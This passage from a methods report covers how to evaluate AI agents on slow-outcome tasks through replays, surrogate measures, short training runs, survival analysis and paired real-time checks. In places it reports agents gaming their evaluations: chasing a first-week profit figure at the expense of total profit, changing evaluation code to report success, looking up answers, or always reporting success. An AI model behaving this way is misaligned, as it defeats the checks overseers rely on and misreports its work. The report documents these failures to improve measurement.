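The evaluator can build a new replay from later events, but has to wait for them to happen. Suppose a model's training data end on 30 June. With a two-month buffer and a three-month replay, the replay covers September to November, so the first run can't start until December. After that, the evaluator can repeat it as often as needed, and each run takes hours. A replay therefore saves little time on a new model's first test, but a lot on later runs. It is least useful just before a release, when there may be only a few weeks of events that the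 model hasn't trained on. Paleka and colleagues note that this period has been getting shorter, because developers now train on data from closer to the release date.

Scores from different periods aren't directly comparable, since some months are harder to predict than others. Running an older model on both periods would show how much the difficulty changed. Ma and colleagues instead decide for each question which models may answer it, so an old question stays usable for any model whose training cutoff precedes it. Two models with different cutoffs can then be compared only on questions that come after both cutoffs.

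### Live forecasting tests

In a live test, evaluators ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the answers. This prevents leaks from the future, but the test can't be rerun. Wang points out that a model released next year can never trade on the days covered by today's live leaderboards. With a replay, evaluators can change one thing at a time, as Goel and colleagues did when they varied the supply of news.

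The forecasting platform Metaculus runs one such test each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI forecaster.

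ForecastBench, another live test, has similar results. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench collects new questions and results every night. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with people with excellent forecasting records. Those people last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation.

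These results look much better than FutureSim's, but the tests differ. Alexander notes that the top AI forecasters are usually specialised systems, whereas FutureSim mostly tested general-purpose agents running on models from early 2026. FutureSim also has no human score on the full set of questions, so its low scores don't show that AI forecasts worse than people.

Live tests can also make later replays more reliable. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that models made at the time, and Zhang and Stadie used them as the leak-free comparison for GPT-5.5. An evaluator who also saves the news available each day can replay the same questions to any model with an early enough training cutoff.

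## Scoring before the outcome arrives

A replay needs a record of past events, and it doesn't work when the agent's actions would have changed those events. An evaluator who can't use a replay or wait for the outcome may still be able to score a slow task early. Experts can judge the agent's plan before anyone carries it out. An early measurement, such as a shop's first-week profit, can stand in for the final outcome. Or the evaluator can stop the run partway and give credit for what the agent has done so far.

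### Judging the plan

An expert can judge a plan in an hour, but a plan the expert rates highly may not work. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured the difference between how good research ideas look as proposals and how well they work when carried out. In an earlier study, experts had scored proposals for research on language models, some written by researchers and some by an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one of these proposals, 19 of which were written by people and 24 by the agent.

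The researchers chose their topics, and each received a random idea within those topics without knowing who had written it. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and handed in their code and a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know who had written the ideas, wrote 181 reviews.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, proposed | Human ideas, carried out | Model's ideas, proposed | Model's ideas, carried out |
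|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

When judged as proposals, the model's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ones on all four measures. After execution they scored lower on all four, though with 43 projects that reversal could be due to chance. It is more certain that the model's ideas dropped further than the human ones. The difference was significant on every measure and was 1.3 points on the overall score. An evaluator who compared only the proposals would have overrated the model's ideas, relative to the human ones, by that amount.

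The proposal scores also poorly predicted which individual ideas would do well. Overall scores before and after execution correlated at −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. With so few ideas, the true correlation could be moderately positive (the 95% interval for the model's ideas runs from about −0.5 to 0.3), and disagreement among reviewers would also weaken the measured correlation.

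Si and colleagues found that reviewers of proposals tended to assume that the method would work. Reviewers of finished projects could look at the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs. Some of the model's plans were infeasible, including one that relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Six of the model's plans called for people to rate the outputs. The researchers replaced those ratings with automatic scoring to save time and money, a change they didn't make to any of the human ideas. Even without those six, scores for the model's ideas dropped significantly more than scores for the human ideas.

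The researchers also spent less time on the model's ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113. That might explain some of the drop, although reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups. The study covers only ideas for prompting techniques, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model. Newer models may write better plans, or plans that are more persuasive but no better.

Carrying out the ideas cost about $114,000 in pay and bonuses, plus computing, which helps explain why evaluators settle for judging plans. Experiments to check the plans are even rarer in laboratory biology. Si and colleagues note that earlier projects using AI to suggest new drug uses and treatment targets tested only one or two ideas each. Those were presumably the most promising ideas, so their results don't show whether a high grade on paper predicts success in the lab. To find out, a laboratory would have to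 grade a few dozen protocols and then try a random sample, including some with low grades. A protocol can fail for reasons no reader could see, such as an enzyme that lost its activity in storage.

Evaluators can learn more from reviewers by asking narrower questions. A reviewer could give the probability that a method beats a named alternative by two points, as in a forecasting test, instead of rating how effective the method sounds. The evaluator can check those probabilities on the ideas that somebody later carries out. A day of pilot work can also expose problems such as a missing dataset.

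### An early measurement in place of the outcome

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that stands in for a final outcome that hasn't arrived. Cancer trials often measure the size of tumours, for example, because a comparison of survival would take years. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice stated a condition under which this works:

W ⊥ Y | S, X

W is the treatment, Y the final outcome, S the surrogate and X whatever the evaluator knew beforehand. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". In words, once the evaluator knows the surrogate, also knowing the treatment doesn't help predict the final outcome.

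*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, a 2024 paper, splits the condition for a valid surrogate into two requirements. The treatment must affect the final outcome only through the surrogate, and nothing unmeasured may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. A shop's location, if unmeasured, violates the second requirement when it affects both first-week and quarterly profit. First-week profit then predicts quarterly profit well, but raising it without improving the location may raise quarterly profit less than the correlation suggests.

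One surrogate rarely captures everything, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a single prediction:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The surrogate index is the average final outcome among past cases with the same early measurements and background. The evaluator calculates it from past cases, where the outcome is known, and applies it to the new ones. The difference in the average index between treated and untreated cases is an estimate of the long-term effect.

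The estimate depends on Prentice's condition and on a fair comparison between the two groups, usually through random assignment. It also depends on comparability, meaning that the same early measurements lead to the same outcomes in the old cases as in the new ones. The evaluator can't test Prentice's condition with these data, because the old cases don't record the treatment and the new ones don't yet have an outcome.

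Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California that had nine years of results from four places. They hid the long-term results for Riverside and built the index from the other three. The first six quarters of data on jobs, earnings and welfare payments were enough to get close to the programme's true nine-year effect on employment in Riverside, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full data. However, all four places belonged to the same state programme, and participants had no obvious reason to try to make their sixth-quarter results look good.

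### When the agent aims at the early measure

Suppose that over 90 days, past shops earned an average of four times their first-week profit. An evaluator gives an agent a shop that would normally earn $300 in its first week, and the agent offers discounts.

| | First week | Rest of the 90 days | Actual total | Total predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without discounts | $300 | $900 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
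| With discounts | $500 | $400 | $900 | $2,000 |

The customers only bought earlier than they would have. The discounts added $200 of profit in the first week and cost $500 later, so the shop lost $300 overall, while the index predicted a gain of $800. Prentice's condition fails because first-week profit is no longer enough to predict total profit. An ordinary shop that makes $500 in its first week earns $2,000 in total, but this one earns $900.

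The index could still be right about most actions a shop might take. Better product photos might add $50 in the first week and $200 over the 90 days, as the index predicts. But an agent that maximizes first-week profit will choose the discounts. It searches through many possible actions, and those that raise first-week profit by reducing later profit have an advantage in that search. The past shops earned their first-week profits mostly through location, products and demand, which also drive later profits. The more freely an agent can search, and the more strongly it pursues first-week profit, the less its shop resembles those in the data.

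Software has a similar problem. Kapoor and colleagues point out that many agent solutions to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source projects, pass the tests but contain code that maintainers would reject. Passing the tests is an early measure of the outcome that matters to a project, which is whether its maintainers accept the code.

Online companies have a lot of experience with surrogates, because they run thousands of short experiments a year and want to know the long-term effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought an effect rarely changes direction between the short and the long run. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the same metric, multiplied by a conversion factor if necessary.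 The shop example uses this kind of surrogate, with a conversion factor of four.

A change's short-term effect rarely reverses in the long term, but the exceptions include pricing experiments and games that push players to spend until they leave, which is a concern for anyone testing a shop agent. Changes to content quality can also cause reversals. Facebook relaxed its rules against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, who were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. Reversals may be rare partly because the people who design the changes generally want their company to do well in the long run.

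High agreement between early and late results can also hide many errors. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix in which decisions after two weeks would have matched those after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that a surrogate index selected 65% of the changes that the two-month results supported, and that 79% of its selections were correct. If 20 of the 200 changes were real successes, the index would have selected 13 of them, missed seven and wrongly selected three or four others. The early and late decisions would still agree about 95% of the time, because most of the changes made no clear difference.

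Choosing a better target reduces the problem. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for deciding which customers a company should treat. A rule that maximised revenue over the first one to six months didn't detectably beat the company's existing practice, whereas one based on an index of 18-month revenue did better. But that rule only chose among treatments the company had already tried, and an agent running a shop can invent new ones.

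An evaluator can add early measures that discounts would make worse, such as the share of orders at full price. This helps only if some past shops offered large discounts, since otherwise the data can't show how a low share relates to later profit. The evaluator can also tell the agent to maximise 90-day profit and keep the index secret. The agent then has no reason to prefer a good first week to a good quarter, although it may still favour quick results out of habit.

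### Short training runs

Training an AI model can take weeks, so researchers often test changes on small models or in short runs. The result of the short run is a surrogate for the result of the long one, and researchers sometimes have the resources to check it against the long run.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released autoresearch. In this system, an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the score improves. It can run about 12 experiments an hour. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped.

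The agent had worked on a 12-layer model. Karpathy then applied all 20 of its changes to a 24-layer model. nanochat's *Leaderboard* tracks how long it takes to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests. With the changes, that time fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

This is a success for short runs, but a limited one. Karpathy tested the 20 changes together, so some may have done nothing on the larger model, or made it slightly worse. With 700 attempts, a few will also look good by luck. If one useless change in 100 passed the five-minute test, about seven of the 20 would be flukes. The check was also a fairly short run, only about 22 times as long as the original experiments.

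Even the full run is a noisy test. Before the agent's changes, Karpathy trained the same 24-layer model seven times with identical settings, and three runs fell short of GPT-2's score. Anyone relying on a single full run could therefore have rejected a good change or accepted a useless one. For the new record, Karpathy averaged five runs.

The batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment of its weights, needed to change for the larger model. Half a million tokens (pieces of words) suited the 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with a million. Doubling the batch size and slightly cutting the training data reduced the training time from 2.91 hours to 2.76.

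Other gains carry over to larger models but shrink. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's weights during training. Several newer ones had been reported to be up to twice as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. The best were 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. Much of the claimed advantage came from poorly tuned baselines, since tuning a single setting made one widely used AdamW recipe up to twice as fast. An agent can likewise earn a high score by improving on a badly tuned starting point.

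One of those optimizers, Muon, shows that an idea from short runs can still matter at the largest scale. It came out of a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible. Entrants cut the training time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. In an analysis of the contest, METR (2026) notes that the developers of two much larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted Muon.

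The effect of a change can reverse between a small test and a larger one. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), an agent ran about 100 experiments on image-recognition models over ten weeks. It first tuned a small model on a dataset with ten kinds of image, then moved to a larger model and a dataset with 100 kinds. Three settings that had hurt the small model helped the larger one.

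| Setting | Effect on small model's accuracy | Effect on large model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blending training images) | −0.68 points | +0.77 points |
| Label smoothing (discouraging overconfident answers) | −0.13 points | +0.30 points |
| Drop-path (skipping parts of the network at random) | −0.46 points | +0.60 points |

The agent didn't notice that its old choices might no longer apply, and revisited them only after a person told it to tune the settings again. It also never proposed repeating experiments with different random seeds, so the smallest of these reversals, for label smoothing, may be due to chance.

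Short runs can also lead researchers to reject changes that would have helped later in training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) describes a method called Hyperball that starts slightly worse than the standard approach and overtakes it towards the end of training. Combined with Muon, it was equivalent to training 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as with AdamW, and its lead grew in longer runs. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports that another optimizer, ADANA, also gained on AdamW as training got longer. One possible reason is that models learn easy patterns first, and the signal from harder ones is so faint that the optimizer has to average over more of the training run to pick it up.

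Karpathy plans for larger laboratories to have agents tune small models, then test the best ideas on larger and larger ones. This filters out gains that disappear with scale, but a change rejected in the first short run never reaches the larger models. METR cites research finding that the largest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. A five-minute test is most likely to undervalue those innovations.

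Two precautions are easy to take. The first is to let each short run finish its own learning-rate schedule. Researchers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, as training proceeds, and Wen and colleagues found that this can change which optimizer is ahead. A complete five-minute run is therefore a better guide than the first five minutes of a long one. The second is to test at several model sizes, which shows whether a 40% gain on a small model shrinks as the model gets larger.

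### Partial credit

When a task has many steps, an evaluator can give credit for those the agent has completed. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours, uses an average of 27 checks per task. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks within 500 steps, but its average partial score was 54.8%. If the completed tasks earned full marks, the uncompleted ones averaged about 43%.

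Partial scores help distinguish agents that would otherwise all get zero, but they are much less useful for predicting whether an agent will complete a task. On the longest tasks in the benchmark, partial scores stayed high even though almost no runs succeeded. For example, an agent can do nearly everything in an expense claim correctly and still file it for the wrong amount.

Slow tasks make this worse because the easy steps tend to come first. In the week-long advertising trial, an agent could write the adverts, set up the campaign and divide the budget on the first day. If those were seven of ten equally weighted checkpoints, it would score 70% before it had learned anything from a customer. An evaluator with enough finished runs could instead score an unfinished run by the success rate of those that had got equally far. That score is also a surrogate index, and an agent that knows the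 checkpoints can exploit it. *OSWORLD 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the places along the way, a driving route also passes.

### Runs that haven't finished

When an evaluator stops a run before its outcome arrives, the evaluator knows only that any success would have come later. Counting the run as a failure makes the agent look worse than it is, unless the claim is about success within that time limit. Leaving the run out usually makes the agent look better than it is, because quick successes are the most likely to arrive before the run is stopped.

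Survival analysis counts each unfinished run, which statisticians call censored, for the time it lasted. Medical researchers developed the method for patients who are still alive when a study ends. Suppose ten agents each try to win a first customer for a new business, and the evaluator has access to the model for 14 days. Four runs start nine days late, so they last only five days.

| Day of run | What happens | Runs still going beforehand | Estimated share successful so far |
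|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Two agents win a customer | 10 | 20% |
| 5 | Access ends for the four late runs | 8 | 20% |
| 8 | One agent wins a customer | 4 | 40% |
| 12 | One agent wins a customer | 3 | 60% |
| 14 | Access ends for the last two runs | 2 | 60% |

The estimated share still without a customer is

(1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

where each d is the number of successes on a given day and n is the number of runs still going just before. Here that is 8/10 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.4, so an estimated 60% succeed within 14 days. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Counting every unfinished run as a failure would give 40%, and dropping the unfinished runs would give 100%. With only ten runs, the 60% is very uncertain, with a standard error of about 21 percentage points.

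The method assumes that runs that stopped early would otherwise have continued like the rest. Whether that is true depends on why they stopped.

| Why the run ended | How to treat it |
|---|---|
| Access ended on a date fixed in advance | As unfinished |
| A server crashed for reasons unrelated to the task | As unfinished |
| The agent gave up or went bankrupt | As a failure |
| The agent used up a budget that was part of the task | As a failure |
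| The evaluator stopped it because it looked hopeless | Neither is safe: "unfinished" makes the estimate too high, and "failure" may make it too low |

If the four runs that ended on day 5 had stopped because the businesses went bankrupt, they could never have won a customer. The correct success rate would then be 40%, and treating those runs as unfinished would overstate it by half. Late starts can also distort the estimate if conditions change, for example if the late runs fall in a holiday week when nobody buys.

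The estimate also covers only the first 14 days. The two unfinished runs don't show how likely a first customer is after that, so the evaluator has to make an assumption to predict success by day 30. If agents kept winning first customers at the average rate so far (four in 74 days of running), about 80% would have one by day 30. If agents without a customer after two weeks never won one, the figure would stay at 60%.

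## Checking a shortened test against real time

An evaluator who can do some real-time runs can measure the distortion directly by running a random sample of tasks both shortened and at full length, then comparing the scores. Everything except the wait should stay the same, including the model, the scaffold, the tools and the rules about human help.

The shortened and real-time versions should get the same budget for work. The real-time version also needs a separate allowance for the wait, or checking during the wait could use up the work budget and end the run early.

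Evaluators have to choose the tasks at random. If they pick the tasks with the shortest waits because those are easiest to run, they will probably measure the distortion where it is smallest.

### Forty tasks run both ways

Suppose an evaluator has 440 tasks, runs 40 of them both ways and runs the other 400 only in shortened form. The 40 pairs come out like this:

| | Succeeds in real time | Fails in real time |
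|---|---|---|
| Succeeds when shortened | 16 | 12 |
| Fails when shortened | 4 | 8 |

The agent scores 70% on the shortened versions (28 of 40) and 50% in real time (20 of 40), so the estimated distortion is 20 percentage points. If b tasks succeed only when shortened, c succeed only in real time, and there are n pairs, the standard error of the distortion is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which is √14.4 / 40, or about 9.5 points. The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 39 points.

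An exact test is safer with so few tasks. If shortening made no difference on average, each of the 16 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would happen about 8% of the time. The 40 pairs therefore suggest that the shortened test is too easy, but they don't establish it.

If the other 400 tasks also score 70%, the evaluator can subtract the distortion and estimate a real-time success rate of 50%. The uncertainty carries over from both parts:

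√(0.7 × 0.3/400 + 0.095²) ≈ 0.098

The corrected estimate has a standard error of 9.8 points, so the true rate could be from about 31% to 69%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 40 pairs, so running 10,000 shortened tasks instead of 400 would only reduce the standard error to 9.5 points.

Halving the standard error of the distortion takes 160 pairs, four times as many. Halving the standard error of the corrected estimate takes about 194, because adding pairs doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the 400 shortened tasks. At about $1,000 per real-time run, which is what the App Store experiment cost, going from 40 pairs to 194 would raise the cost from $40,000 to $194,000.

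### When the correction is worth making

In this example, the evaluator would do better to ignore the shortened tests. The 40 real-time runs alone also give an estimate of 50%, with a standard error of only 7.9 points. The two versions give different results so often that the correction adds more noise than the 400 extra tasks remove.

Statisticians have a more flexible version of the correction, called prediction-powered inference, which can give the shortened results less weight:

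estimate = R + λ(S₄₀₀ − S₄₀)

R is the real-time score on the 40 pairs, S₄₀ is the shortened score on the same pairs, and S₄₀₀ is the shortened score on the other tasks. Setting λ = 1 gives the correction above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the shortened tests. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that a suitable λ can guarantee an estimate at least as precise as one from the real-time results alone.

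*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives the best weight to give the shortened runs and a rule of thumb for planning. When shortened runs greatly outnumber real-time runs, they reduce the number of real-time runs needed by a fraction of about R², the square of the correlation between the two sets of results. Here the correlation is 0.22, so R² is about 5%. The best weight is also about 0.22, which gives a standard error of 7.7 points. The 400 shortened runs add about as much precision as two extra real-time runs would.

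A consistent distortion is much easier to correct. Suppose the agent had passed eight tasks only when they were shortened and none only in real time, with the same scores of 70% and 50%. R² would then be 43%, and the 400 shortened runs would add about as much information as 25 real-time ones.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried this on real robot arms that pick up objects, using 60 paired trials and hundreds of additional simulations. When simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, the simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%, and at 0.59 they reduced it by over 20%. In a third experiment the correlation was about zero, and the simulations saved no trials. The savings were smaller than the rule of thumb predicts, partly because the researchers used a method that stays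 valid with few trials.

They also found that they could easily raise the correlation by running the simulation from 20 slightly different positions for each real starting position and averaging the results. An evaluator of AI agents could similarly run each shortened task several times to average out differences between runs.

A correction measured with one agent may be wrong for another. For example, SentinelBench's longer waits may have hurt the agent that slept between checks more than the one woken by an event. To rank two agents by their real-time performance, an evaluator therefore needs paired shortened and real-time runs for both.

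### Simulated customers and real ones

Simulated users are one source of distortion, and the best measurements of it come from customer service tests in which researchers replaced them with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests about flights and online orders. They compared these people with 31 language models in the same role, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

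The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, reaching 77.8%, so simulation overstated it by up to 14 points. The simulated customers were more polite, gave more of the necessary details at the start and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

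Making the simulation more realistic proved difficult. Four models trained specially to imitate users or human behaviour produced lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role-playing instructions. They also rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect what they had learned about people. Some of its behaviour became more human, but the average gap between its success rates and people's grew from 18 to 29 points.

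Errors can also cancel out in an average. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 τ-bench tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, so that a GPT-4o agent succeeded on 50% of attempts overall with simulated users. With people in the United States it succeeded on 45.2%, only about five points less. But at a typical level of difficulty the two rates differed by 15 points. On tasks it always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39% of the time with people.

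Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They based the levels on five simulated runs per task, and a task that scored zero out of five can't score lower in a new test. Even so, an evaluator should check whether the distortion is similar for easy and hard tasks before subtracting the same number from every score.

The correction also depends on who takes part. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A correction based only on the first group would overestimate how well the agent serves the second.

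Neither study included a long wait, and the participants were playing roles, so the conversations couldn't show whether a customer with a real missing parcel would give up after two days of silence. The results are good evidence that simulated customers can make an agent look better, but an evaluator can't use the 14-point figure to correct a simulated month of sales.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then testing a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking of agents stays the same. They also found that people rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic grader had marked as failures. An evaluator should therefore use the same grader for the shortened and real-time versions of a task, or the difference between graders will look like an effect of the wait.

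### Accelerated life testing

Engineers have been shortening slow tests for decades. To find out whether a part will last 12 years, a manufacturer tests it under heavier use, more heat or higher voltage and calculates how long it would last under normal conditions. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a washing machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, a compression factor of 14, the median falls to about ten months.

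The calculation works only if the bearing wears out after the same number of loads at either speed. Faster use can make a product fail after fewer uses or more. A toaster that has no time to cool between uses may break sooner than it would in a kitchen. Some parts of copying machines last for more copies when the machine prints faster, so a fast test makes them look too durable. A product can also deteriorate while idle, and Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list ignoring idle time among the common pitfalls of these tests.

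The main requirement is that the cause of failure stays the same. In an older guide to such tests, the standards organisation ASTM says it is crucial that this assumption holds. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes in which the diodes began to fail in a new way at the highest temperature and current. When engineers included those results, they got physically impossible estimates of the diodes' life in normal use, so the analysts left those results out.

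An agent can fail a shortened test for different reasons than it would fail in real time. When a week is compressed into ten minutes, it may fail because its model is too slow, whereas over a real week it may fail because it loses its notes or stops checking. An agent could therefore score 70% on both versions because of different weaknesses, and fixing the failures in the short test might not improve the real result at all. An evaluator should record the cause of every failure in both versions, as well as the scores.

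Escobar and Meeker also cite a warning that acceleration factors of about ten are reasonable, but much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination". Compressing a week into ten minutes gives a factor of 1,008. Engineers do sometimes use large factors, and the same review calculates one of 586 for testing an electronic device at 160 °C instead of 90 °C. But that calculation relies on a physical law about how temperature affects reactions, and on experience with similar devices. Nobody has a comparable law for how an agent's behaviour changes with the length of a wait.

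### Cheaper checks

When real-time pairs cost too much, evaluators can still rule out some explanations for a score.

Evaluators can run the test at several lengths. If the score falls sharply between ten minutes and three hours, the wait affects performance. If it stays level, they can rule out a large effect within three hours, but not one that starts later. Extending the trend to a week gives only weak evidence, because very different curves can fit the same results, such as scores of 80% at ten minutes, 75% at 40 minutes and 70% at 160 minutes.

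| What happens as the wait grows | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 160 minutes | One week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score drops equally with each doubling | 80% | 75% | 70% | 55% |
| The agent has the same risk of failing each minute | 80% | 78% | 70% | About 0% |
| The score stops falling after 160 minutes | 80% | 75% | 70% | 70% |

With 100 tasks at each length, the standard errors are over four points, so the evaluator couldn't tell these curves apart. None of the curves accounts for new problems that appear later in the week, such as a login that expires after a day. A few runs lasting a day or two would help more than many extra runs at 20 or 30 minutes.

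In a simulated environment, evaluators can also stop the clock while the model is thinking, as Gaia2 did. If the score hardly changes, they can rule out the model's speed as an important cause of failure in that simulation. The comparison doesn't test patience or memory over a real wait, because neither version includes one.

Tasks in which nothing happens can expose agents that give up early or always report success, but a small number of them can't rule out a high failure rate. An agent that passes all 20 such tasks in SentinelBench could still have a failure rate of up to 14% on tasks of this kind, at the 95% confidence level. Getting that limit below 5% takes 59 passes without a failure, and even then the result applies only to waits as long as those in the test.

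The last option is to run one case at full length and read its logs. One run can show that the task is possible, and it can also reveal a cause of failure that the short test could never produce. A single clear example of such a failure disproves the assumption that both versions fail for the same reasons. A run without one doesn't prove the assumption, since a single run has an 80% chance of missing a problem that affects one run in five.

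Reading the logs also helps to separate the effect of the wait from faults in the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which a score misrepresented what an agent could do. In one, a scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In others, agents looked up the answers online or changed the evaluation code to report success. If a fault like this affects only one version of a task, the evaluator may mistake it for an effect of time.

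### Which way each method errs

An evaluator who can't measure the distortion can at least work out its likely direction. In the table, "measured" means researchers have compared two versions of a test or checked a prediction against an outcome, though rarely over a week or more. "Argued" means the entry is based on reasoning or arithmetic.

| Method | Likely error in the score | Cause | Warning sign | Basis |
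|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated clock that stops while the agent thinks | Too high | Slow models meet deadlines they would miss | The score falls when thinking uses up time | Measured on five-minute tasks |
| Simulated clock that skips quiet periods | Too high | The agent doesn't have to keep watching | Every jump brings news | Argued |
| Shortened wait, watching tasks | Too high | The agent has fewer chances to give up | The score falls as the test gets longer | Measured up to two hours, with small or uncertain samples |
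| Shortened wait, urgent tasks | Too low | Model calls use up too much of the time allowed | Most failures are late actions | Argued |
| Simulated world with a language model playing people | Usually too high | Simulated people are too cooperative | They never complain or leave out details | Measured in customer service |
| Simulated world with fixed rules | Either | The rules omit some real problems and some good solutions | The agent does well by exploiting one rule | Argued |
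| Replay | Too high | The agent gets information from after the simulated date | The score drops suddenly at the training cutoff, or under a stricter search filter | Measured in forecasting |
| Judging a plan | Too high | Reviewers assume that the method will work | Reviewers see no results or pilot data | Measured on research ideas |
| Early measurement that the agent tries to maximise | Too high | The agent improves the early figure at the expense of the later one | The early figure rises while related measures get worse | Argued |
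| Counting unfinished runs as failures | Too low | Some successes would have come later | Many runs are still going when the test ends | Argued |

A test can have several of these errors at once. A simulated shop might have customers who are too easy to please and a deadline that is too tight, and these errors could cancel out for one agent but not another. NREL, a US energy laboratory, warns that a bad accelerated test of solar panel materials can approve a product that fails early or reject the better material.

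### A reporting checklist

Readers can judge the direction of these errors only if evaluators publish how they handled time. In their survey of long real-world tests, Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every report lacked at least one basic element, such as a record of human help, public logs or an account of cost alongside capability. For tests of tasks with slow outcomes, a report should cover seven points:

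1. **Clock rule:** which one the test used, and whether thinking counted.
2. **Compression factor:** its size, with a list of anything that didn't shrink.
3. **The outside world:** who or what played the customers, reviewers and competitors.
4. **Excluded tasks:** how many tasks the evaluators left out because their outcomes were too slow.
5. **Waiting costs:** what the agent spent on waiting, separately from what it spent on work.
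6. **Interventions:** when, why and how people helped.
7. **Real-time checks:** how many tasks the evaluators also ran at full length, how they chose them, and how the results differed.

SentinelBench, the benchmark of imitation websites, shows how the checklist works on a published evaluation.

| Item | SentinelBench |
|---|---|
| Clock rule | Events play out while the agent thinks. The clock starts when the agent opens the first page, so slow start-up doesn't count against it |
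| Compression factor | None can be calculated, because the scripts don't copy particular real waits. The 30-second grace period stays the same at every speed |
| The outside world | Scripted events, with people, companies and messages written by AI models |
| Excluded tasks | No meaningful count, because the researchers had each task written to fit into ten minutes |
| Waiting costs | Partly covered: the researchers report the cost per task, but combine waiting with other work |
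| Interventions | Software starts, stops and scores the runs without human help |
| Real-time checks | No comparison with the real websites. The 40-minute runs are longer simulations |

Maldaner and colleagues give enough detail to fill in most of the table, and their results support comparisons between ways of waiting on short tasks. A median cost isn't enough for planning, because in the 40-minute version, running the agent that slept between checks cost as much as $31.15 on some tasks, nearly seven times the median.

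The last row would be fairly easy to improve for some tasks. In one, the agent has to watch a software project's page until 2,000 people have marked it as a favourite. An evaluator could give the same agent a sample of real public projects that are close to a round number of favourites, let it watch them for a week, and compare its success rate with its score on the imitation site.
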